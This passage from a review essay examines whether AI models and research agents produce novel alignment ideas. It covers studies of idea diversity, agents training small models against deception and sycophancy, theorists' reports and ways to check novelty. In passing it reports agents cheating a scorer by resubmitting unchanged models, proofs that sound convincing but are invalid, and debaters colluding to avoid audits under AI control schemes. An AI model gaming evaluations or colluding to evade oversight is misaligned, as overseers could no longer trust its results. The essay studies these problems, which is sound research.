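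The gap was larger in machine learning, where 59% to 82% of the models' ideas proposed a bridge, against 14% of human ideas. Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. For two of the models, the verb was "integrate" in 34% of ideas, against 2% for people. The verb was "replace" in 9% of human ideas and 1% of the models' ideas. People typically changed one specific part of an existing method, while models typically proposed joining two popular topics.

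Low quality does not fully explain the pattern. By the sorting model's ratings, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a precise problem slightly more often than human ideas did, but they still tended strongly to be bridges. A bridge can also be more than recombination in the sense used for the forum canon, because the label describes how a proposal is presented, and a synthesis can contain something new, as Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump did. The study therefore shows that models strongly tend to connect existing work, but it does not show how many of their ideas are extensions.

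Part of this preference may come from the set-up. The main prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and told it to use only the papers supplied, which encourages it to connect them. The human authors had no such restriction and could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading. Their ideas had also survived peer review. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. The model that sorted the ideas, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the nine under test, although two of the authors checked its labels on 150 papers and largely agreed with them.

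Chen and colleagues tested some of these explanations on two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Removing the language about synthesis lowered Qwen's share of bridges from 50% to 45% but raised DeepSeek's from 52% to 55%. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers increased bridging in both models. Letting the models reason at length before answering also increased it, to 71% for Qwen and 59% for DeepSeek.

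### Research agents told to be novel

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied systems whose prompts contain firm instructions to move away from familiar ideas. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from mathematics to medicine, using five models in each of five set-ups. Four were agent frameworks, programs that take a model through several steps such as searching the literature, criticising a draft and revising it. The fifth was a single prompt. Each run started from five related papers.

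Tang and Yang measured two distances between embeddings. Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, and they compared it with the breadth of human papers from that area. Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the centre of its five starting papers, and they compared it with the same distance for later papers that cited at least one of those five.

| Set-up | What the prompts say about novelty | Breadth | Exploration distance |
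|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Propose one novel idea | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | Be very creative; make sure ideas are novel | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | Find original problems and innovative methods | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Co-Scientist | Rank competing ideas partly by novelty | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | Be "unlike anything seen before" | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | – | 0.599 | 0.410 |

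All five set-ups fell short of the human papers on both measures. The overall gap in breadth was modest, at 7.5%, and appeared in all twelve fields except mathematics.

It is harder to tell whether the novelty instructions had a small effect or none, because every set-up included one. The frameworks also differ in many other ways, and the four that could search for more papers all moved further from their starting point than the single prompt did.

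Agent Laboratory had the most forceful wording. Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but also the most similar to one another. This may be because its prompts tell the model to specify machine-learning models and datasets in every plan, even if the starting papers are about pancreatic cancer or forest governance. That would make the ideas less like their sources and more like one another. Tang and Yang do not discuss this possibility. If this explanation is right, the result provides little evidence about the effect of asking for novelty, but it illustrates that an idea can be far from its sources and still be typical of the system that produced it.

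Tang and Yang also used a model to check which parts of each idea were new. About 90% of the ideas contained a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. They give no equivalent figures for human papers, so this imbalance may be normal in science. The imbalance would matter more in conceptual alignment research, where the main contribution is often a better question.

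Four of the five were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, well below the strongest systems of 2026. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1% of the runs. Its ideas had the lowest breadth, at 0.518, so there is no sign here that a stronger model solves the problem.

### Could short prompts and default settings be to blame?

Most of these experiments used brief, impersonal requests. A researcher who explained a problem at length, rejected the obvious answers and kept asking for others might get different ideas. On this view, models return familiar ideas because of how people ask, and they could produce much more variety than they usually do.

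There is good evidence that prompts affect how varied a model's answers are. Murthy and colleagues found that changing the prompt raised the diversity of colour choices about three times as much as changing the temperature, and even unrelated or scrambled sentences in the prompt increased diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid what most language models would write. All five made the embeddings of the answers more varied. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%.

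However, the number of different ideas hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the original answers were as varied as 3.3 equally common ideas. The most effective rewordings raised this to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The rewordings also roughly doubled the share of answers that the researchers could not classify, so some of the extra variety may have been stranger phrasing.

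For research in general, the best evidence comes from *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. It then checked how much of the research people published in 2026 had already appeared in those proposals. Some prompts named only the research area. Others assigned each run its own topic, and one version also let the models look up earlier proposals.

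With that last version of the prompt, the diversity of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ideas in machine-learning systems rose from 17% to 53%, compared with 85% for human papers. Their match rate with the 2026 papers rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%, while the human papers matched one another at a rate of 13.6%. The prompt made the proposals more varied but brought them only slightly closer to what researchers went on to do. Experts who didn't know the ideas' source also gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper shared, so these were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

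The rival explanation is therefore partly right. Default prompts make a model repeat its most common answer more than necessary, and simple changes can bring out rarer ones. A user who asks once will probably miss an idea that appears in 1% of answers, but asking a hundred times gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. However, a gap between models and people remained even with longer context, extended reasoning and elaborate agent frameworks, so short prompts cannot be the whole explanation. None of these studies tested an expert working with a model for days, so the size of the gap under the best conditions is unknown.

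### No sample of alignment theory

None of these studies sampled forum-style alignment theory. The closest evidence comes from AI agents working on empirical alignment problems, and those agents have also tended to converge on similar approaches. Convergence could be worse in conceptual alignment research because its literature is so small, or milder if the field's open questions are unusual enough to have no standard answer.

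Chen and colleagues' category "formal derivation" covers new theorems, formal models and conceptual distinctions, which are the main products of agent foundations and of much other alignment theory. Under the original prompt, it accounted for only 1.4% of Qwen3-8B's ideas and 1.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, and "formalize" was among the verbs that people used more often than the models did. However, the models could choose what kind of contribution to make, and nobody had asked them for a distinction or a definition. A fairer test would be to give the models a handful of forum posts, ask for a distinction or a definition, and compare the answers with what forum writers published after the models' knowledge cutoff.

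## What do models produce when asked for alignment research?

AI agents now produce methods that work on alignment problems with a measurable score, and they build most of these methods from published techniques. No comparable measurement exists for conceptual alignment research. The evidence there comes from a few theorists, who mostly report that models are good at finding known facts and poor at anything new.

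### Agents that train models to behave better

The most detailed evidence is about empirical alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten known failures in small open models. (The comparison of human and model research ideas, whose first author is also called Chen, is a different study.) The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user) and jailbreaks (disguised requests that get a model to help with something harmful).

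A separate team worked on each failure. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and described its choice in a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

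Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 22% overall, although the ordinary average is 35%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark, for resistance to instructions hidden in documents, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another.

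The methods generalized better when the agents worked on several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Gains varied widely on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. The best method closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 82% for deception.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts and probably benefited from luck. Some agents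 tried to exploit luck by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods confirmed as cheating.

### One training method for each failure

The agents' proposals for any one failure were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, in which the target model writes truthful answers and then learns to give them even when a user pushes back. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. The sycophancy proposals build on a 2023 paper about synthetic training data, and most of the power-seeking proposals use a standard algorithm from the same year. The agents were therefore following the canon of machine-learning papers rather than the forum canon.

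These percentages describe broad types of training, and proposals of the same type could differ in substance. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The most effective method the agents found recombined known techniques by using steering to make a less sycophantic version of the target model, then training the original to imitate that version.

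The winning method for deception, for example, contained only a small new part. The target model correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia when a user asked plainly, but it tended to abandon such answers if the user offered a tip for a pleasing one or if it had to continue a document that gave the capital as Sydney. The agent's method and the best human idea both train the model to keep the answer it gives without pressure, and both cite the same earlier paper on this approach. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. The agent added pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Such pairs appear in 55% of all the agents' proposals, so the winner differed from the human idea largely because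 of a habit of the system that produced it.

Proposals also became more complex over a run. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so there is little sign that the additions helped. Similarly, models tended to integrate existing work rather than replace it when they proposed research ideas from existing papers.

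The agents may have converged because they thought of the standard methods first, but the set-up also encouraged it. The rules barred them from training on a stronger model's answers, which helps explain why 74% of the methods used the target model's own answers. Reinforcement learning was rare because it seldom fits into half an hour on one processor. The agents could also see each other's scores and reuse each other's code. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they started by training on example answers and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better.

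Sometimes the popular method was also the better one. In a follow-up on sycophancy, agents that could only train on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. When Chen and colleagues also let them train the model to match a frozen copy of itself, the agents reached 18.7%, and 84% of the methods that preserved the model's general abilities used the new option. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an agent that switched to this kind of training did so partly because of the evidence and not only out of habit.

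### Measuring the variety of methods

To measure how varied the proposals were, Chen and colleagues had a model sort them into families of methods drawn from the literature, between seven and ten for each failure. They then calculated the Shannon entropy. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the proposals belongs to family *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The maximum of *H* is log₂ of the number of families, so eight equally common families give 3 bits. Dividing *H* by this maximum gives the normalized entropy used earlier for research ideas.

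Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture than bits. Suppose 98% of proposals belong to one family and 2% to another. The dominant family contributes 0.98 × 0.029 ≈ 0.03 bits and the rare one 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.11 bits. The total is 0.14 bits, and 2 to the power 0.14 is about 1.1, so the proposals are hardly more varied than if they all belonged to one family. A 50/50 split would give 1 bit, or two families.

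Averaged over the ten failures, normalized entropy stayed near 0.5, falling slightly over time. For a failure with eight families, 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits, or 2.8 equally common families. That is more varied than the 98% figure suggests, partly because the families group methods differently than the broad types of training do. Teams also differed widely. Most settled on a single mechanism partway through, while those working on privacy violations and reward hacking kept exploring to the end.

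The agents' best scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell. Chen and colleagues observe that runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and they describe this exploratory phase as the productive part. The timing is weak evidence that diversity helped, because the best score so far rises fastest at the start of almost any search. If 150 methods had scores drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the expected best after the first 38 would be 98% of the expected final best.

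In another experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately added variety. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one human idea, and teams whose agents each had a different human idea. Early in the search, teams with different ideas had an entropy of 1.9 bits (equivalent to 3.7 equally common families), against 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams with a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families). The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but by less than the uncertainty in the averages.

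### Different starting points helped in an earlier study

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reached a different conclusion about starting points. It studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with ideal training, a strong model that reaches 75% with the weak model as its teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75.

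Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 0.97. Each agent had received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. When Anthropic left out these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt the agents' results.

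Several differences could explain why varied starting points helped in April but not in the jailbreak experiment. The April agents received hints, while the later agents received complete proposals and were told to implement them faithfully first. The later agents also had a literature survey and ran on a newer model. Standard methods may also have worked well for jailbreaks but badly for weak-to-strong supervision, in which case abandoning them early would help only in April. Neither study tested these explanations.

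The April methods also generalized less well than the 0.97 figure suggests. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics tasks that the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding tasks. The second-best method lowered performance on coding tasks. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement, although it ran only one trial and used a simple scoring method.

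### Blocking familiar proposals

If agents return to standard methods by default, researchers can reject those methods to see whether the agents can do anything else. Chen and colleagues first had to score novelty, and they used two measures. Dissimilarity is how far an idea lies from existing literature, and surprise is how unlikely it is that a researcher who knew that literature would think of it. An obvious remedy for a failure nobody had studied could score high on dissimilarity but low on surprise, while reversing one term in a well-known method could do the opposite.

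| Score | Dissimilarity from earlier work | Surprise to a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Matches a published technique | The field's default method |
| 21–40 | A close variant | An obvious combination |
| 41–60 | Related, but with a substantial new part or combination | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
| 61–80 | Most parts have no close published counterpart | A combination or part that most researchers would not try |
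| 81–100 | Nothing similar in the literature | A new training signal |

Three Claude models each scored every idea twice, and the researchers averaged the six scores. The models could search the web and were told to look for earlier work before giving a high score. They judged only the central training mechanism, not how complicated the method was or whether it worked.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search for sycophancy and power seeking, but let a method proceed to training only if a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 gave it a surprise rating above 60. An agent whose proposal failed could try again any number of times.

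| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the agents' winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the agents' winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Effect of the filter on benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on behaviour in a separate audit | Worse | Much better |

Without the filter, the agents' winners scored slightly higher than the human ideas. Both were close to the border between an obvious combination and a modest adaptation, so people in this experiment also proposed familiar ideas. Both groups were trying to raise a score under tight rules, and known techniques are a sensible way to do that. The experiment did not compare how diverse the two groups' ideas were, and 30 human ideas spread over seven failures would be too few for a precise comparison.

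Some of the rise to 64 and 66 came from the test's design, because the filter's judge was also one of the models that scored the winners. How reliably such judges recognise novelty is a separate question. More informatively, agents could get past the filter with methods that still worked, so they were capable of more than their usual proposals. A filter makes a model try again when its proposal is judged not novel enough, whereas the instructions to be novel in Tang and Yang's study let the research agents decide for themselves whether they had complied.

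The audit shows why novelty is a poor goal on its own. It used Petri, in which one model converses with another over several turns and tries to draw out bad behaviour. For power seeking, the novel method was far safer than the default winner. For sycophancy, the novel method scored better on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. There was only one filtered search for each of the two failures, so it is unclear which outcome is more typical.

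### The conceptual work came first

Both studies are what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" research. Before the agents started, people had decided what counted as sycophancy, chosen benchmarks to represent it and set the rules for an acceptable method. They had also decided that a small model supervising a larger one was a useful stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. An argument that this comparison fails, perhaps because a weak model's errors differ in kind from a person's, would have been conceptual alignment research, but it would not have raised any agent's score.

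In the sycophancy task, with training on example answers alone, the best methods closed 37% to 41% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but less than 2% on one about social sycophancy. An agent might also have asked whether the two benchmarks measure the same failure and whether a single remedy makes sense. But the score was a geometric mean, which steered the agents toward finding a method that improved results on both.

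Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Anthropic likewise says that it chose an unusually suitable problem and that most alignment problems are less neat.

Convergence could be more harmful in conceptual work, where ideas aren't scored. An agent that starts with a poor training method soon sees its result on the leaderboard, and the agents did change their approach when another method scored better. A model that starts with the standard argument about deceptive alignment gets no such signal, so if the argument is wrong, the model and other agents that read its output could keep elaborating it.

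### What theorists say about using models

Reports from alignment theorists are the closest evidence on conceptual work. In early 2025, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, reported in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that he kept trying to speed up his research with AI but found it useful only as a sounding board. He would describe a technical problem, ask for a solution and receive a plausible proof. When he read the proof closely, he would find a step that assumed what he wanted to prove. He often no longer read the answers.

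Demski found the errors harder to spot as the models improved. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while, and he needed longer still to find the holes in proofs from OpenAI's o1. He was surprised that the models reached the conclusion through an invalid step. Because they discussed established mathematics fluently, he would have expected them to write mostly valid steps and fail to reach the conclusion. He inferred that training favoured convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflicted.

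A reader objected that "AI that produces slop" means almost the same as AI that doesn't work very well. If so, the problem should fade as models become more capable, since a system that talks nonsense can't accomplish much. Demski replied that models can become good at tasks with quick feedback and still be bad at extrapolating beyond them. He described a developer who thought a new programming tool was like magic, then grew steadily less impressed over a few hours, apparently because the tool worked best on the simple examples people try first. The agents that reduced sycophancy had quick feedback, so their success is compatible with his view. Improvement at long arguments that nobody can check quickly would count against it.

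A more recent report comes from a March 2026 LessWrong thread, *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?* The person who started the thread hoped models could act as "insight-searchers rather than just theorem-proving machines". The most detailed answer almost certainly came from John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, since it describes working with "David" and a later reply tags Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell.

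According to this answer, David tried to give a language model a task at least once a day on average when the two were working. The models were most useful as an improved search engine for finding known facts relevant to the problem. They could often write useful code from familiar pieces, and occasionally they completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, they were "almost always useless" and produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

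Readers later asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, had changed this, and the replies in the LessWrong thread were inconclusive. One person had noticed no significant difference but admitted they had become lazy about testing. Another, who was still trying both, said the new models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well. A commenter also wrote that Anthropic's coding agent had dramatically sped up their programming even before Fable, although its taste in research code was mediocre.

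There has been more progress on proofs. Later in 2026, work that relied heavily on language models and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, appears to have settled two open problems about natural latents, which are part of Wentworth and Lorell's theory of why different agents arrive at the same concepts. One result was a counterexample to a conjecture, and the other was a proof. Demski had suggested a similar safeguard in 2025, saying he could always ask a model for a machine-checkable version of its proof and count a refusal or failure against it.

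If both results hold, models have helped extend agent foundations, because neither result was in the canon and each answers a question researchers cared about. But people had already posed both questions in a form that a proof or counterexample could settle, so the results do not contradict the complaint that models rarely offer a useful new concept.

### How much the testimony can show

Demski and the March commenter describe proofs that assume their conclusions and sentences that mean nothing. Neither complains that models repeat LessWrong, and these failures are neither restatements nor recombinations of the canon. An empty answer may even look original to someone who checks only whether it has appeared before. These reports are therefore evidence about whether models can extend the canon, but little evidence about how often models repeat it.

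The evidence also comes from very few people, and they are not independent of each other. Demski opens his post with Wentworth's argument that plausible but wrong AI output is a central danger, which he finds persuasive. Both work on unusually abstract problems, for which models have little relevant training text. Their work makes them good judges of whether an answer makes sense in their own field, but their experience may not represent conceptual alignment research as a whole. A model asked about the incentives of AI companies, for example, could draw on a large economics literature.

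The reports also don't record how many attempts failed. Suppose a researcher asks for a new idea 60 times and gets nothing useful. With a true success rate of 5% per request, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so even 60 straight failures could not rule out a rate of nearly 5%. At that rate, 150 requests, roughly the number of scored methods in one of the agents' searches, would yield seven or eight useful ideas. The calculation treats requests as independent, which favors the models, because a model that keeps returning the same answer gets fewer real chances.

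Somebody would still have to find those seven or eight ideas among 150. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for weak research taste, and that evaluating work could then become the main bottleneck. The agents could rely on a scoring program, but if a theorist needed an hour to find the flaw in each plausible answer, 150 answers would take almost a month of full-time work. A researcher who stops reading them, as Demski often did, saves that time but will miss any good idea among them.

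The reports also differ in which models people used and how much effort they put into using them. Demski wrote about models that are now almost two years old, and his complaint about proofs is probably more outdated than his complaint about creative work. The March comment predates Fable. None of the reports includes full prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the theorists supplied long explanations, rejected obvious answers or ran many attempts in parallel. Such details could matter a great deal, because the April agents did much better with a vague suggestion than with none, and worse with a rigid workflow.

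The testimony is good evidence that, up to early 2026, capable theorists who regularly tried models got little new conceptual work from them in ordinary use, but it can't establish that the models were incapable of it. A theorist could learn more by writing down twenty open conceptual questions, giving each new model the same prompts and number of attempts, and asking colleagues to judge the answers without knowing which model or person wrote them.

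## How can an idea be checked against what has already been written?

Someone who gets a promising alignment idea from a model needs to know whether the canon already contains it. No program can settle this reliably, but a person can get a long way in five steps:

1. State the idea in one plain sentence without forum vocabulary.
2. List its parts, including any assumption that the conclusion needs.
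3. Search forum posts and comments, papers and neighbouring disciplines for each part and for the combination.
4. Name the nearest earlier work.
5. Write down what the idea adds to that work.

The last step is to decide whether the idea is a restatement, a recombination or an extension. The check can't show whether the model copied anything, because a model can also reinvent an old idea.

### Where each step can go wrong

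The plain sentence can be too vague. "An AI may behave well only while people are watching" fits both deceptive alignment and Bostrom's treacherous turn, so a comparison based on it would make the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues look like a restatement. The sentence has to include the reason as well as the conclusion. In deceptive alignment, the reason is that the system expects training to change its goal if it misbehaves.

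Splitting an idea into parts can make anything look old, since every new idea uses some familiar ones. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model making this mistake with a machine-learning idea that joined two concepts. The model first called the idea novel, as human reviewers had. After reading papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Finding every part separately therefore shows little about whether an idea is new until someone has also searched for the combination.

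Word searches miss ideas that go by another name. A search for "mesa-optimizer" would not find Arbital's older article, which calls such systems daemons. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of novelty measures that count shared words. Searching by embedding finds more paraphrases, but embeddings capture a text's topic better than its claim. "Surprise retraining removes the payoff from deception" and "Surprise retraining leaves some payoff from deception" would probably have very similar embeddings, although they contradict each other.

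Embeddings can also mislead about how closely an idea follows its sources. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), models read computer science papers and proposed research questions. Experts found many of the questions narrow and too tied to the papers. But by embedding similarity, GPT-5.5's questions were slightly further from the papers than the questions human authors went on to pursue.

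Many old ideas are in comments rather than posts. The *Half baked AI safety ideas thread* has 61 comments, and its instructions are to post each idea as a separate comment. A search of post titles would find only the thread. Other ideas were never posted on the forum. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov called a model-written comment "likely novel" because he expected that LessWrong had hardly discussed its subject, a state in which chat models act like raw text predictors. He had already posted about that subject on Twitter.

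Searching neighbouring disciplines requires using their terms. An economist would search for "inspection" or "moral hazard" where a forum writer would search for "oversight". Language models can help with this translation, and the theorists who find these models useless for new ideas still use them to find known facts.

Naming the nearest earlier work requires a rule for when two differently worded ideas are the same. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses two such rules for deep-learning research. The looser rule mainly requires the same research direction and type of contribution. The stricter one also requires the same central object and defining mechanism. In conceptual alignment research, the reason supporting a conclusion corresponds to the mechanism. Under the looser rule, almost any argument about deceptive alignment would count as a repeat of the 2019 paper.

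Finally, what the idea adds may be false or trivial. False claims are often new, and showing that a proposal is new doesn't show that it is worthwhile.

### One model-written idea, checked

The forum post *Automated alignment research abductively* lists papers that Liz Lemma, an automated assistant, wrote after reading published alignment work. One of them, "Debate-as-Compliance", builds on a paper about debate, a method in which AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can tell who is right. According to the post, "Debate-as-Compliance" treats a disagreement or an aborted debate as a "suspicion signal" that triggers an expert audit. It then works out how audit costs and caps on penalties affect the best amount of auditing, and how better records can replace random audits. The formulas may be easy to check, but only argument can settle whether they describe real debates.

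In plain words, the idea is to have two AI systems argue about a piece of work, call in an expert if they disagree or one gives up, and use the cost of a check and the largest possible penalty to decide how many other cases to check. Stating it this way reveals that the post's description does not say who would be penalized. This matters because a fine can deter a company, but it is less clear what would deter a model.

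The idea has five parts, and each has a well-known predecessor:

- **Two AI systems argue to help a weaker judge.** Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018.
- **Disagreement shows where to look.** Cryptographers have studied clients who give the same computation to several servers and investigate only if the answers differ.
- **Experts check only suspicious cases.** In AI control, a line of research that assumes a model may be working against its users, a weaker but trusted model scores outputs for suspicion and people audit the worst ones.
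- **The right number of checks depends on their cost and on the penalty.** The economist Gary Becker analysed this trade-off for crime in 1968.
- **Better records reduce the need for checks.** Financial auditors test fewer transactions when a company's internal controls are reliable.

The nearest earlier work is probably AI control, which already has a suspicion signal and a limited number of expert audits. "Debate-as-Compliance" takes its signal from a debate instead and adds penalties. Suppose cheating gains 1 and the largest penalty is 4, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an audit reaches 25%. If debate exposes 20% of cheating, random audits need to cover only 6.25% of the other cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25). If better records raise the exposed share to 25%, random audits can stop. These results follow from applying Becker's reasoning to a signal supplied by debate,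 so this part of the idea is recombination.

Two debaters that had both cheated could agree with each other to avoid triggering the audit that follows a disagreement. Disagreement would then no longer expose cheating, and the rate of random audits would have to rise to 25% again. If the paper is the first to show when debaters would collude in this way, that result could be an extension. The provisional label is therefore recombination, pending a check for this result in the paper and then in the literature on collusion. A thorough search, including comments, might also find a closer predecessor than AI control.

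### Idea atoms

A person can check one idea by hand but not thousands. A method from machine learning could automate part of the work, although its inventors use it to generate ideas. In *Alien Science*, later expanded as *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) started from 7,339 conference papers about language models. A model condensed each paper to about two pages and extracted a total of 39,028 short statements that make sense on their own. An algorithm grouped statements with similar embeddings, and a model wrote one description for each group. The result was a vocabulary of 2,457 "idea atoms", with about three in the average paper.

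Two small models then learned from these atoms. The coherence model learned which atoms occur together in papers. For a sequence *S* of *n* atoms, its score is the average log probability of each atom given the ones before it:

*C*(*S*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

If three atoms have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the product of the probabilities is 0.001 and the score is log(0.001)/3, the same as if each atom had a probability of 0.1. The availability model was trained on atoms grouped by author instead of by paper, and it estimates how likely typical researchers are to come up with a combination given what they have worked on. Artiles and colleagues sampled 10,000 combinations from the coherence model and kept 300 that ranked well for high coherence and low availability.

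The expanded version tested whether such scores predict real research. Artiles and colleagues used papers up to 2024 and a coarser vocabulary of 191 atoms to rank all 1,143,135 possible sets of three. The 10,000 most coherent sets included 762 of the 2,424 that appeared in papers from 2025, while chance would give about 21. These hits came mostly from familiar combinations, whose atoms had already occurred together in earlier papers. The method was only modestly good at predicting the 1,411 sets that were entirely new, finding 29 against 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to low availability raised this to 40, but giving it most of the weight left no hits.

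To check a model's output against prior work, someone could break it into atoms and look up every earlier text with the same combination. But the vocabulary of atoms is fixed, so the method can recognise or produce only recombinations, as Artiles and colleagues acknowledge. In the first version, 42% of the statements did not fit any group, and the researchers left them out of the training data. A group needed at least five similar statements, so a concept that only one paper had introduced would usually be left out. The excluded statements are therefore the first place to look for extensions.

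Adapting the method to forum posts would take several changes:

- The corpus would need comments as well as posts, and also papers and work from neighbouring disciplines. Otherwise an idea borrowed from economics would look new.
- The atoms would have to be claims with their reasons, where the original ones are often techniques. Grouping by embedding would also need an extra step to separate a claim from its denial.
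- Each atom would need a label for whether the writer accepts or rejects it. Forum posts often discuss an idea in order to attack it, and a coherence model would wrongly learn that the idea and the objection fit together.
- Availability would have to reflect what people read. Many forum users know the whole canon but have written about little of it, so their own posts would make familiar ideas look out of reach.

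A good test of the method would be to build its vocabulary from texts written before 2019 and then run it on the paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It should match "mesa-optimizers" to the earlier term "daemons" and find no match for the three conditions for deceptive alignment.

### How expert ratings changed once researchers tried the ideas

Researchers often ask experts how novel an idea seems instead of searching the literature. In the best-known example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting language models. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 5% remained after the team compared embeddings and removed near-duplicates. Another model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed the proposals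 without knowing who had written them. They rated the system's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers' ideas.

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, chosen at random within their preferred topics. The researchers spent about 100 hours per project and wrote a short paper, which a new group of experts reviewed blind. The table gives the ideas' average ratings out of 10 before and after they were carried out.

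| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

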